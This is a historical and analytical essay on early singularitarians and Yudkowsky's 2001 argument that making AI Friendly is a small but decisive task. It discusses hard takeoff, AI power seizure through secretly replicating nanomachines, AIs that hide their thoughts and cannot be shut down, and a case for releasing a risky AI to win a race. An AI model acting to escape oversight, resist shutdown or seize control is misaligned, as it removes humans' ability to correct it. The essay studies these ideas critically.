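# Friendly AI as a small but critical task: an argument of the early singularitarians

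## Who the singularitarians were and what they meant by Friendly AI

Singularitarians expected technology to produce intelligence greater than human, thought this desirable, and worked to bring it about. They met on internet mailing lists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, did the most to define the group through his writing. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that set out to build a greater-than-human intelligence. "Friendly AI" was his name for an AI that would benefit people and continue to do so however capable it became. In June 2001 he argued that making an AI Friendly would be a small part of the work of building one, but that the future of humanity depended on it. Both claims rest on a view of how AI would arrive that predates the singularitarians.

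### The Singularity

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core idea in 1965. In a passage that the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* reproduces, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could do the same. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", and people would have to build only the first machine.

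Good's argument implied that machine intelligence would grow, but not how fast. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, proposed a timescale. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, followed by an exponential runaway, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thought developments that people had placed a million years off would probably come in the next century. For the fastest case, he cited the novelist Greg Bear, who had imagined the major changes happening within hours. This illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. John von Neumann had used it much earlier, in a conversation about accelerating technology that Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958.

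AI was only one of the routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. The singularitarians mostly bet on AI, and Gordon Worley, in his undated *Singularitarian FAQ*, explained why by describing a feedback loop. In his scenario, programmers write a generally intelligent AI and teach it to design computer processors. It designs a processor twice as fast as its own and moves to it. It then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half the time, and the one after that a quarter.

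If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits inside four years. Worley could therefore write of technology progressing "infinitely fast". But this works only if each new processor is no harder to invent than the last and can be manufactured in ever less time. Worley's answer to the manufacturing problem was nanotechnology, the construction of machines molecule by molecule, though he conceded that the nanotechnology of his day was not good enough. He offered no answer to the problem of invention getting harder. He also thought that software mattered more than hardware, so the processor example is more an illustration than a forecast.

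### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, a member of a group of technological optimists called the Extropians, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". That definition included believers who dreaded the Singularity or did nothing about it.

Yudkowsky wanted a word for people who did something. In a later remark preserved in an Alignment Forum entry, he recalled that Plus "didn't do much with it", and that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and Plus agreed. By April 1999 he was already using it his own way. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible".

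Yudkowsky (2000) then gave a formal definition in *The Singularitarian Principles*. Singularitarians were people who think it is good to build an intelligence greater than human intelligence, and who act to make it happen. He quoted an older definition, in slightly different words from Plus's, and made two changes to it. The ending "-arian" would now mean an active advocate, and "Singularity" would mean the event itself instead of the idea of it. He also gave rough percentages for how fully someone met the standard, with 25% for helping when a chance came up, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them.

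Other principles further defined the group. Under "Globalism", a person who hoped to be the first to upload his own mind into a computer and leave everyone else behind did not qualify as a Singularitarian, even though he would be trying to cause a Singularity. Under "Nonsuppression", Singularitarians did not try to ban or delay the technologies they feared. Yudkowsky opposed regulating nanotechnology even though he expected it to lead to a short planetwide war. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would soon grow into a law against AI. He traced this attitude to the group's roots in libertarian science fiction and anarchocapitalism. Because Singularitarians ruled out slowing a dangerous technology, they had to put most of their hope in designing it well.

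The meaning of "singularitarian" took a while to settle. In December 2001 Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, circulated a revised glossary of Extropian terms and mentioned "singularitarian" among the obvious entries he had not yet added (More 2001). In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil broadened it to cover anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for their own life. The argument about Friendly AI began among the activists.

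### The Extropian and SL4 lists

They argued by email. The members of the older forum, the Extropians list, were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind. More defined an Extropian as someone who seeks to overcome these limits, live indefinitely long and become more intelligent. In one very good discussion, which ran for two weeks in September 1998, members debated Vinge's idea with Vinge himself. The economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and Yudkowsky also took part. The selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) open with Finney asking whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

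Yudkowsky admired the Extropians but also found them frustrating. In his 1999 announcement, he described their list at its best as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also repeated the usual complaints that the list had too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His own list would admit members by application. He said it had plenty of intelligent people but little money, so a millionaire would face a lower bar. Its charter excluded philosophy, ethics and morality, with small exceptions, and referred anyone who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians.

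SL4 became the more lasting forum. Its first message went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had invented to measure how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. Members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. In April 2001, a subscriber who signed as Arctic Fox (2001) pointed people to two current threads there, one on building a self-improving AI as open-source software and one on how the Singularity Institute should deal with the press.

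Yudkowsky ran SL4 more strictly than the Extropians were used to. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". According to the SL4 site, the attached chat room was only sometimes friendly to newcomers, and the mailing list was less so. There was no feud between the two groups, though. The Extropy Institute lent its server for that first chat, and Worley sent readers with further questions to either list. SL4's selectiveness still matters when reading its discussions, because a claim about Friendly AI there would meet hard questions about design but fewer about whether a self-improving AI was coming at all.

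### Seed AI and hard takeoff

Yudkowsky (2001) set out the whole theory in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length text that appeared on 15 June 2001. Its default case is a single "seed AI", an AI that programmers design for self-improvement. A seed AI understands its own program and can rewrite it, so beyond some point it carries on its own development. This is Good's loop without the need to build new machines, because a better program can run on the existing hardware.

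If that loop runs fast, the result is a hard takeoff, in which an AI reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. Yudkowsky contrasted this with a slow takeoff, in which the AI needs months or years to pass the human level. He thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, and expected that the first AI to go through one would hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

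His second reason for planning around it applied even if it was unlikely. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue might assume half the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer designs the bridge for ten times the traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted designers of Friendly AI to be conservative in the engineer's sense and assume that the AI changes quickly and without human help, that it can alter its own goals at will, that it could probably hide its thoughts, and that nobody will be able to shut down a faulty first version. A design that works under those assumptions should also work under milder ones.

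### Friendliness without a list of rules

Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by any AI advanced enough to pursue its goals by planning in the real world, including AIs far beyond that level. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a shorter article from the previous month, defines it more plainly as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity.

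The definition concerns behaviour and leaves the mechanism open, so a Friendly AI need not feel friendship. But Yudkowsky excluded any mechanism that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false, since a self-improving AI would outgrow it. His working model of benefit was "volition-based". The AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to do something about them where it sees them, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. Each individual would then decide whether life is better than death.

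The term "Friendly AI" would have made most readers in 2001 think first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. Yudkowsky understood the appeal of an absolute ban on killing, because any exception looks like a loophole. But he asked whether a doctor is unfriendly for giving a terminally ill patient a lethal injection at the patient's informed and explicit request. If not, the ban is wrong in at least one case, and nobody can list all such cases in advance.

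The right action can also depend on facts the rule-writer does not know. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller should send cars to whichever side is safer, and a programmer who hard-coded "drive on the right" would be guessing which side that is.

Sceptics often replied with the story of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the story frightens people only because everyone who hears it can tell at once that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that people have some inner machinery for making that judgement, and that an AI that fully understood this machinery might need no list of prohibitions. This is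 a good argument against writing rules, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain that full understanding, which is the hard part. An AI could also understand the judgement perfectly well without caring about it.

He did see the second difficulty, so he divided the job into three parts. Friendship content is getting a given decision right, Friendship acquisition is the ability to learn what is right, and Friendship structure is what makes the AI want to learn it. Programmers would almost certainly make mistakes in the content, so the design had to let the AI find and repair them, which a fixed list of laws cannot do.

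Yudkowsky thought only the structure was a problem specific to Friendly AI. Acquisition was probably harder in absolute terms, but anyone who could build an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness would already have solved the general problem of learning. Counting acquisition as part of building the AI makes Friendliness look like a much smaller task. What remains is mostly a piece of architecture, which he thought of as bounded, like the genes for a brain region and unlike a lifetime's memories.

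### A small task on which everything depends

The claim is about both size and consequences. In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that Friendliness would take at most a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI. On the consequences, he wrote, "What is at stake in Friendly AI is, simply, the future of humanity." Either part could be true without the other. Friendliness might be a huge task on which everything depends, or a small one that hardly matters because AI improves slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes.

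The estimate was Yudkowsky's and shouldn't be attributed to the whole movement. Worley was similarly optimistic but put no figure on the work. He rated the chances of a bad Singularity as high at the time of writing, but expected them to fall significantly "within the next few years" as Friendly AI became a reality. As a last resort, he was also willing to have computers try out programs by something like artificial evolution until they found a Friendly one. Yudkowsky thought that evolving whole populations of AIs would make Friendliness substantially more difficult.

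"Small" can mean that the work takes few hours, little money or little insight. The estimate of a tenth is about hours, meaning the time programmers spend designing, coding and teaching the system. Money is not a very good measure of those hours, because a short job may need expensive computers, and a low budget may show only that nobody has paid for the work. A job that takes few hours may also need a lot of insight, since a ten-line correction that takes an afternoon to type may take a year of thought to find. Yudkowsky could therefore have been right about the hours even if Friendliness turned out to need deep new theory before anyone could begin to write the code.

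## The plans of 1999 and 2000, before Friendliness was a separate task

About eighteen months before Yudkowsky estimated how much of the work Friendliness would take, he published a plan for building a seed AI. He announced it to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000 in an email, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which gave a target date of 2010 and a table of contents with the size of every section. No heading mentioned the AI's goals. The longest section, at 28 kilobytes, covered what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI, and the section on software patents was 16 kilobytes.

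### From a programming language to a superintelligence

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) tried to describe every technology, project and expense needed to get from the world of 2000 to the first greater-than-human intelligence. He dated the idea to the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he thought he saw a complete path to a self-improving AI. He worked backwards from the finished seed AI to something that one or two programmers could start on immediately.

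The easiest place to start was Flare, a new programming language. Flare would use a single format for programs and data, which other programs could easily read and label. Aicore, an open-source AI framework, would accompany it. A developer who wanted an AI to reason about cash flow, for example, would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and Aicore would supply the general ability to plan and predict.

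Yudkowsky wanted early versions of Aicore to do the mundane and profitable work of helping companies write and debug software. If it saved them money, an AI industry would grow around it, and thousands of outside programmers would improve the framework. The work would also suit a future seed AI, since an AI that understands programs has a start on understanding itself.

In time, AIs could translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code, which would let them read and optimise their own code. Yudkowsky doubted that this would be enough, because an AI might be very good at improving existing designs but unable to invent new ones. The final project, which he called Elisson, would therefore need its own research effort. Its programmers would explain every part of the AI's design to the AI and give it the goal of thinking better. Once it looked capable of improving itself to superintelligence,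 they would quietly rent the best supercomputer they could find, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars, and run the AI on it.

He expected the AI to take over the leadership of the effort and develop advanced nanotechnology in the Institute's basement, probably within a couple of days. Its microscopic machines would then multiply in secret until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The plan would end well only if the AI wanted to protect people.

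### What he asked of readers

In the Plan's budget, Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 would start the work and $300,000 would sustain it for three years. This would pay for two developers, himself on Aicore and another on Flare. With about $10 million, the Institute could hire whole teams and professional writers to promote the cause. With $100 million to $1 billion, he thought, the Institute "should definitely be able to make it to the Singularity". He admitted that even the orders of magnitude were guesses.

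Readers without that kind of money could write websites and articles, volunteer as programmers, or perhaps help draft grant proposals. He expected to need at least a thousand readers for each useful one. He also advertised for someone to run the proposed Singularity Institute, because he saw his own job as building Aicore and thought he had the wrong personality for a founder. Anyone could join his Singularitarian mailing list.

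In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which carries the same date as the announcement, Yudkowsky asked for commitment more than for particular jobs. Under the principle of "Independence", a Singularitarian would carry on even if every other Singularitarian died in a trucking accident. He imagined Alice giving Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hiring Carol to write an AI. None of them would owe the others gratitude or obedience, because each would be using the others to reach their own goal. He admitted that this might reflect his own philosophy more than the group's.

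### Who would choose the AI's goals

The Plan mentions the AI's goals only briefly. Yudkowsky wanted the second version of Aicore to have an "Interim Goal System", since self-improving programs would by then be exchanging code all over the world, and it would be time to start thinking about what might happen if one began improving itself rapidly. The name suggests provisional goals that would serve until the AI could work out better ones. For the third version, he wanted a safe and fairly complete goal system, with almost all the precautions a real AI would need. So he recognised that a goal system could be unsafe, but he treated the goal system as one feature among many, with no project, staff or budget of its own.

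He worried much more about interference. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI is nearly ready when the Institute's directors lose their nerve, meddle with the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted whoever knew most about the AI to make the decision, as with any other feature. He thought it was enough that such a person would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". He also opposed putting the question to a vote. If a democracy of Singularitarians could design the AI's goals, he asked, why couldn't the board or the government?

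His safeguard against bad directors was that the engineers could leave and take the open-source code with them. This would protect a good design from meddling, but it would not help if the engineers themselves were wrong about the goals, and such a mistake might not look suicidal to them.

The lack of a section on goals is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Yudkowsky left most of the AI's design to a companion text, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he had published in 1998. But he was still writing a section on Friendly AI for that text in November 2000, so it probably had not covered the subject at any length before then.

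### Why speed came first

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to get AI because he expected a war to follow nanotechnology, and that war might kill everyone. He estimated that if progress continued at its current rate and none of the other technologies came first, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010, AI around 2020 and the uploading of human minds around 2040. He therefore thought AI had to arrive about ten years ahead of schedule. Given that deadline, he wrote, "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity people got.

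He based this on a standard way of making decisions. You start with a goal and list the possible futures. For each action, you multiply the value of every future by its probability given that action, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total:

value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action × value of the future)

In Yudkowsky's example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity. Another has a 20% chance of leading to war and a 45% chance of leading to the Singularity. He gave no values for these outcomes. If the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth −1 and anything else is worth 0, the first action scores 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 and the second scores 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely. He said that he never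 did the arithmetic himself and used only rules of thumb that he drew from it.

This reasoning treats "Singularity" as a single outcome with a single value, which makes sense only if nearly all Singularities are about equally good, or if nothing people do beforehand affects how good they are. Suppose instead that only half of all hurried Singularities go well, and that more careful work would raise this to 90% while cutting the chance of any Singularity from 50% to 45%. With these invented numbers, the more careful work raises the chance of a good Singularity from 25% to about 40%.

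Yudkowsky did consider a version of this objection. Some people thought that uploaded humans would make nicer superintelligences than AIs would. He doubted that a mind's origin mattered once it had grown up, and he pointed out that sabotage between the two camps would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and war more likely. This is a good argument against sabotage, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to build an AI and make it nicer.

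### The belief that intelligence would bring morality

He could be so relaxed about the kind of Singularity because he believed that a superintelligence would be good. In the April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled a time when he was sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that this would take a form people could recognise as kindness and love. The argument behind this belief goes roughly as follows:

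1. Some things are right and others wrong as a matter of fact, whatever anyone happens to think.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will discover which are which.
3. A mind that knows what is right will do it.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently intelligent mind will do what is right.

If this argument is sound, programmers don't need to work on Friendliness. Writing moral rules into the AI might even be harmful, because the rules would contain the errors of less intelligent minds.

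An argument in the *Principles* supports the second step. Yudkowsky thought that people in earlier ages would have got the deepest questions wrong because they lacked arguments discovered since, and that he would have too, five years earlier. He expected at least as many fundamental arguments to remain undiscovered, so he thought the sensible thing was to create a mind that could find them. This is a reasonable case for humility about one's own moral views, but it gives no reason to think that a mind that finds the right answer will care about it.

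Yudkowsky also drew grim conclusions from this belief. Superintelligences might decide that humans don't matter and break them up for spare atoms. Perhaps, he wrote, the superintelligences would then be right, and humans who understood the issues as well as they did would agree and commit suicide. Even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal that all of humanity could share. Dying to create something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. So the four steps, even if they all hold, imply only that the AI will do what is right. Concluding that it will benefit humans also requires assuming that benefiting humans is right, and by 2001 Yudkowsky had marked the part about kindness and love as "unknown".

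The argument fails at the third step, as the Plan's own method of choosing shows. A mind that chooses this way starts with a goal and ranks futures by how well they fulfil it. If it is given a complete and correct theory of ethics, it can identify which futures are wrong and may better predict how people will react to them. But its ranking of those futures stays the same unless its goal already refers to right and wrong. A chess program given the information that letting a small child win is kind would still beat small children, because nothing in the program connects kindness with the choice of a move.

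Some philosophers would object that nobody truly judges an action to be right, or fully grasps that it is, without being at least somewhat inclined to do it. This view saves the third step but undermines the second, since a mind could be extremely intelligent, know everything moral philosophers have ever argued, and still lack moral knowledge in this fuller sense. Either way, the designers would have to explain where the inclination comes from. They could give the AI the goal of doing whatever is right, but they would then have to define "right" in terms a program can use, a design task that the Plan didn't include.

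### The Singularity Institute and a smaller plan

In its own history, the Singularity Institute names the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins as Yudkowsky's co-founders. In a note he later added to the Plan, Yudkowsky dated the Institute's creation to July 2000 and declared much of the Plan obsolete. He now thought he understood seed AI better and could build one with fewer resources, so the Institute would have a private research team design it in three stages. The Institute had no current plans to develop the AI as open source, and it might not need an AI industry. The old strategy would remain as a fallback.

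The new plan was cheaper and faster, but it offered less protection. Under the old plan, people would have spent years using simpler AIs and might have learned from how those AIs misbehaved. Engineers who disagreed with the Institute could also have taken the public code elsewhere. A small private team would have less of both safeguards, so more would depend on its getting the AI's goals right.

### What changed in the autumn of 2000

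Members of the Extropians list soon asked about those goals. By early September, a thread that had started as congratulations to "Eli" and "Brian" had turned into a discussion of why an AI would want to be friendly. Michael Lorrey thought that a superintelligence would realise that it owed its existence to humans and needed their help to become independent. He expected it to learn how markets work and solve people's problems in exchange for processing power and autonomy. If one turned out to be a psychopath, he thought it would be put down under proper oversight. He imagined that the Institute would make such controls a main area of its research.

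Yudkowsky replied on 5 September that Lorrey was treating the AI as if it were a person, assuming that it would want independence without explaining "how or why this desire materializes within the seed AI". He argued that only someone more intelligent than a seed AI could oversee it, and that nobody could put down a superintelligence like a wounded pet, so such decisions had to be made before the AI became superintelligent. He also rejected the idea of control, because a programmer decides which desires the AI will have, whereas a slavemaster controls someone who already has desires.

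The third step leaves this question unanswered. If a desire for independence needs an explanation, so does a desire to do what is right. Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion in the message, but he no longer expected an AI to become friendly without deliberate effort. He thought programmers had to make their own altruism as rational and consistent as they could, and then build an AI that was their friend.

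Even so, he wrote that "one does not perform 'research' in this area" and that "one gets it right the first time." This is less reckless than it sounds, because he went on to say that he wanted an AI that could be trusted to recover from its programmers' mistakes. They would have to get that ability right the first time, and the AI could repair the rest. But having only one attempt is a reason to do more research beforehand, and he gave no method for checking that the AI had this ability before it became too powerful to correct.

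On 11 October, Yudkowsky recommended the *Principles* to another member of the list and, looking through them as he wrote, noticed that they needed revision. On 6 November he told a member called Spike that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he "took objective morality as the default assumption". He had also been thinking about it in what he called "morally valent" terms, by which he seems to have meant that he expected an AI to turn out well because that would be good, without asking what would make it happen. He now believed that he could describe everything about Friendliness strictly in terms of cause and effect, and he was writing a "semi-independent section" on it for *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

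Yudkowsky's old view of AI broke a principle he already held. Under "Ultratechnology", he insisted that the Singularity would be a natural event, caused by people pressing the right buttons and not by moral necessity. But his old view relied on moral necessity for a result that the programmers were responsible for.

In the revised *Principles* of April 2001, Yudkowsky left open whether there was any ultimate good and still called it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but he was no longer willing to rely on that. Two months later he published *Creating Friendly AI*, which proposed a design for an AI's motives and estimated how much work it would take.

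## Why a small task was thought to decide the outcome

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. He used that estimate in the policy chapter to work out what people should do if they feared a badly designed AI. A careful project can still finish first if Friendliness adds little work, so its supporters don't need to stop anyone else. But if it adds a lot, careless projects will usually finish first unless somebody slows them down.

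He did not set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. The first AI to go through a hard takeoff will be powerful enough to settle humanity's future.
2. What it does with that power depends on its goals, which depend on how its programmers designed it.
3. Giving it Friendly goals takes little extra programming.
4. Funding and the intelligence of the researchers affect a project's speed far more than this extra work does.
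5. A careful project therefore has nearly as good a chance of finishing first as a careless one.
6. Nobody can stop every AI project in the world, and delay would make a bad outcome more likely.
7. People who want a good outcome should therefore fund careful projects and persuade the others to become careful.

### What the first AI would settle

Yudkowsky mostly assumed in this chapter that one AI would decide the outcome. His picture of success, the "Sysop Scenario", shows how much power he thought it would have. In it, a Friendly superintelligence looks after the solar system much as a system operator looks after a computer. It develops nanotechnology by the quickest route, sweeps the Earth with microscopic machines, and offers each of the six billion people alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system. People may do as they like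 with their own matter, but anyone who tries to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house gets something like an error message. Yudkowsky warned that all this might be completely wrong. But if an AI had that much power and the wrong goals, nobody could correct it.

He also considered a world in which AIs stay near human level and work alongside people. A Friendly AI at an advertising company might refuse to target anyone with cigarette advertisements, and one in a nanotechnology laboratory might work on defences but not weapons. Friendliness would be useful in that world, but much less would depend on any single AI, and people would have time to learn from their mistakes.

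Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to develop selfish desires of its own, as he had told Lorrey in 2000. Human selfishness evolved over a long time, and he thought it would no more appear by itself in a program than a pizza would grow on a palm tree. This addresses the fear that an AI will turn out like an ambitious person, but programmers could still give it a disastrous goal by accident.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranked that kind of accident fourth among eleven sudden disasters that might wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth. Only the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living ranked higher. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, without claiming much confidence in it. His example was essentially the Riemann hypothesis story, in which an AI turns the solar system into computers to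 solve a mathematical problem. The AI does this because its makers mistakenly turned a subgoal, a means to something else, into a "supergoal", which it pursues for its own sake.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called superintelligence the most important invention anyone would ever make. He thought that it could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, but that its designers would have to choose its motivations. One risk he listed was that they would fail to give it "the supergoal of philanthropy", perhaps because they wanted it to serve only themselves. Yudkowsky had come to a similar view in 2000, when he stopped relying on intelligence to produce morality.

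Bostrom's support was not independent. He referred readers to version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's text for further analysis of the mathematical example, and he thanked Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, for comments. Yudkowsky in turn cited Bostrom's ranking. Bostrom's argument also concerns only the task's importance, not its size, since a wrong supergoal could kill everyone whether getting it right takes a week or a century of work.

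### The race between careful and careless projects

Yudkowsky thought that any speed advantage a project gained by ignoring Friendliness "would probably be insignificant" compared with differences in funding or in the researchers' intelligence. Whether he was right depends on how long the extra work takes compared with how much projects' finishing times usually vary.

An illustration with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose two projects are racing to build the first AI. Their finishing times are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two-thirds of such projects would finish between year 8 and year 12. If neither has any extra work, each wins half the time. Now suppose that Friendliness costs the careful project one extra year, which is the full tenth. The gap between the two finishing times then has an average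 of 1 year and a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.83 years. The careful project wins only if luck makes up the missing year:

chance that the careful project wins = Φ(−1 ÷ 2.83) ≈ 36%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The extra year cuts the careful project's chance of winning from 50% to about 36%, so in about one race in seven the careless project wins because of the delay. If the future of humanity depends on the winner, that is a serious loss.

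The result depends on the assumptions. If Friendliness takes only a hundredth as much work as the rest, the careful project wins about 49% of the time. If finishing times have a standard deviation of 4 years instead of 2, it wins about 43% of the time with a one-year burden. If its researchers are good enough to save two years elsewhere, it wins about 64% of the time. Yudkowsky could have been right, but only if the burden was well below his upper limit or the projects differed a great deal. He gave no figures for how much they differed.

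A tenth more programming also doesn't have to take a tenth more time, because a rich project could hire a second team to work on Friendliness while the first builds the rest. But Yudkowsky conceded that Friendly AI might require great depth of understanding, even compared with building an AI, and hiring more programmers may not produce that understanding any sooner. If the careful project has to wait three years for the right theory, its chance in the example falls to about 14%, however few hours the programming then takes.

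A project that cared about Friendliness might also want to slow its own AI down. Yudkowsky discussed a "controlled ascent", in which the programmers limit how fast the AI improves itself so that they can keep working on its Friendliness. This would delay the project even if no one had to write any more code. He advised programmers to keep the ascent quick, especially if their lead was short, because a slow one could let a careless rival overtake them.

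Ideally, Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to be obviously more trustworthy than any human before anyone let it become superintelligent. The programmers might test its decisions with half its mind shut down, or with false information and deliberate bugs. But he accepted that they might have to settle for less. He thought they should release it when the risk that further work would remove was small compared with the risk of a disaster while they waited, such as a nanotechnological war or an unFriendly AI built by someone else.

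Suppose another month of work would cut the chance that the AI fails from 10% to 9%. If there is a 2% chance of disaster during that month, waiting gives a 0.98 × 0.91 = 89% chance of a good outcome, against 90% for releasing the AI now. If the chance of disaster is only 0.5%, waiting is slightly better. A careful project in a close race that chooses the option with the better odds might therefore knowingly release an AI with a 10% chance of failure.

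The argument depends heavily on the size of the task. If Friendliness took as much work as the rest of the AI, the burden in the example would be ten years, and the careful project would win about one race in 5,000. Supporting the project would then be nearly pointless unless someone also held back its rivals.

### Why delay would not help

Yudkowsky opposed having everyone wait until people understood Friendliness better, even as a response to worries about a race, because computing power was growing quickly. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations a second, and this figure was doubling roughly every two years. The power of parallel machines and of the world's networked computers was growing even faster.

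Yudkowsky thought that the intelligence a researcher needs to build an AI slowly falls as computing power grows, because more computing power lets researchers get by with less insight. Once the requirement falls to the level of the best AI project of the day, that project builds an AI. Many people instead expected AI to arrive when computing power matched the human brain.

Faster computers make it easier to build an AI but not to make it Friendly. Once someone knows how to build an AI, making it Friendly is a matter of architecture, content and understanding. So the safest time to build an AI is when computers are only just powerful enough. Yudkowsky hoped that building an AI at that point would still take more genius than making it Friendly, so that anyone who could build one could also make it Friendly. Later, people who could never have worked out a theory of Friendliness would be able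 to build an AI.

He listed five things that would affect how this turned out:

- the intelligence needed to create an AI, which falls as computing power rises
- the intelligence needed to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, which computing power does not change
- the intelligence needed to apply such a theory
- the intelligence needed to accept that Friendliness is necessary
- how much differences in intelligence affect progress in AI, compared with differences in funding and with luck

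If intelligence matters most, the best researchers will tend to lead, and Yudkowsky thought humanity would then be "safer, though not safe". If money matters most, a rich but mediocre project may lead. Its members probably can't invent a theory of Friendliness but may be able to apply one that somebody else has published, if they accept that they need it. Humanity's safety then depends on how widely AI researchers know and accept a workable theory.

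The hope that the best AI researchers will also be the best at Friendliness depends on two doubtful assumptions, that intelligence is a single quantity and that people who could solve the problem will see that there is one. Yudkowsky himself had planned a seed AI while being, in his own word, "cavalier" about Friendliness. He missed the problem because he had a mistaken view about morality, not because he lacked intelligence, and a more gifted researcher could have the same view.

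More computing power would also make a takeoff faster and might allow it to begin with a less intelligent AI. In the extreme case, Yudkowsky thought that someone might create an AI by accident. *Creating Friendly AI* anticipated part of a later argument about "computing overhang". *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), published in the philosophy magazine *Think*, describes a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like intelligence remain extremely hard to find. Once someone finds them, control could pass from humans to machines quite suddenly, because so much hardware would already be available.

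Extra time could still help, because people could use it to think, and Friendliness may need understanding most. Yudkowsky's argument about computing power would be no reason to reject a ten-year pause on both hardware and AI projects while theorists kept working. But he expected any slowdown in practice to hold back AI projects far more than chips, which would probably keep improving at close to their usual rate. Faster chips would make it easier to build an AI after such a slowdown, but no easier to make it Friendly.

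### Ten projects but not a hundred

Yudkowsky stated one exception to the estimate of a tenth. With vast computing power, programmers could use directed evolution, in which they generate many variants of a program, keep the most capable and repeat. They would then need to design very little of the AI, but they would still have to teach it what is right, so Friendship content would become the main use of their effort.

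This happens because the one-tenth figure is relative to the effort of designing the AI. Suppose an AI takes 100 programmer-years to design and Friendliness takes another 10. If directed evolution reduces the 100 to 5, the 10 spent on Friendliness become two-thirds of the total. A project that leaves out Friendliness then needs only a third of the effort, so one such project would beat all those that include it. Yudkowsky thought that humanity might then survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred.

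Another invented example shows why the number of projects matters so much. Suppose each project is careless with a probability of 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that none is careless is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for every project:

ten projects: 0.95^10 ≈ 60%
a hundred projects: 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If surviving "okay" means having a better than even chance, his remark about ten and a hundred is true when each project's chance of being careless is between about 0.7% and 6.7%. At a lower chance, survival is likely even with a hundred projects, and at a higher one it is unlikely even with ten.

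Real projects would not be independent, since their researchers read the same papers and move between projects. If a good theory of Friendliness became standard, careless projects would be rarer, and the odds for a hundred projects might be much better than 0.6%. But if the standard theory were wrong, all of them might fail. Yudkowsky wanted academics to know about Friendly AI, but he also worried that they might become fixated on one theory.

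So his claim that the burden is insignificant holds only while computers are powerful enough for a well-designed AI but not for an easily evolved one. After that, the extra work decides who wins. He knew this, and it was one reason he thought it best to create a Friendly AI shortly after computers first made one possible.

### The case against regulation

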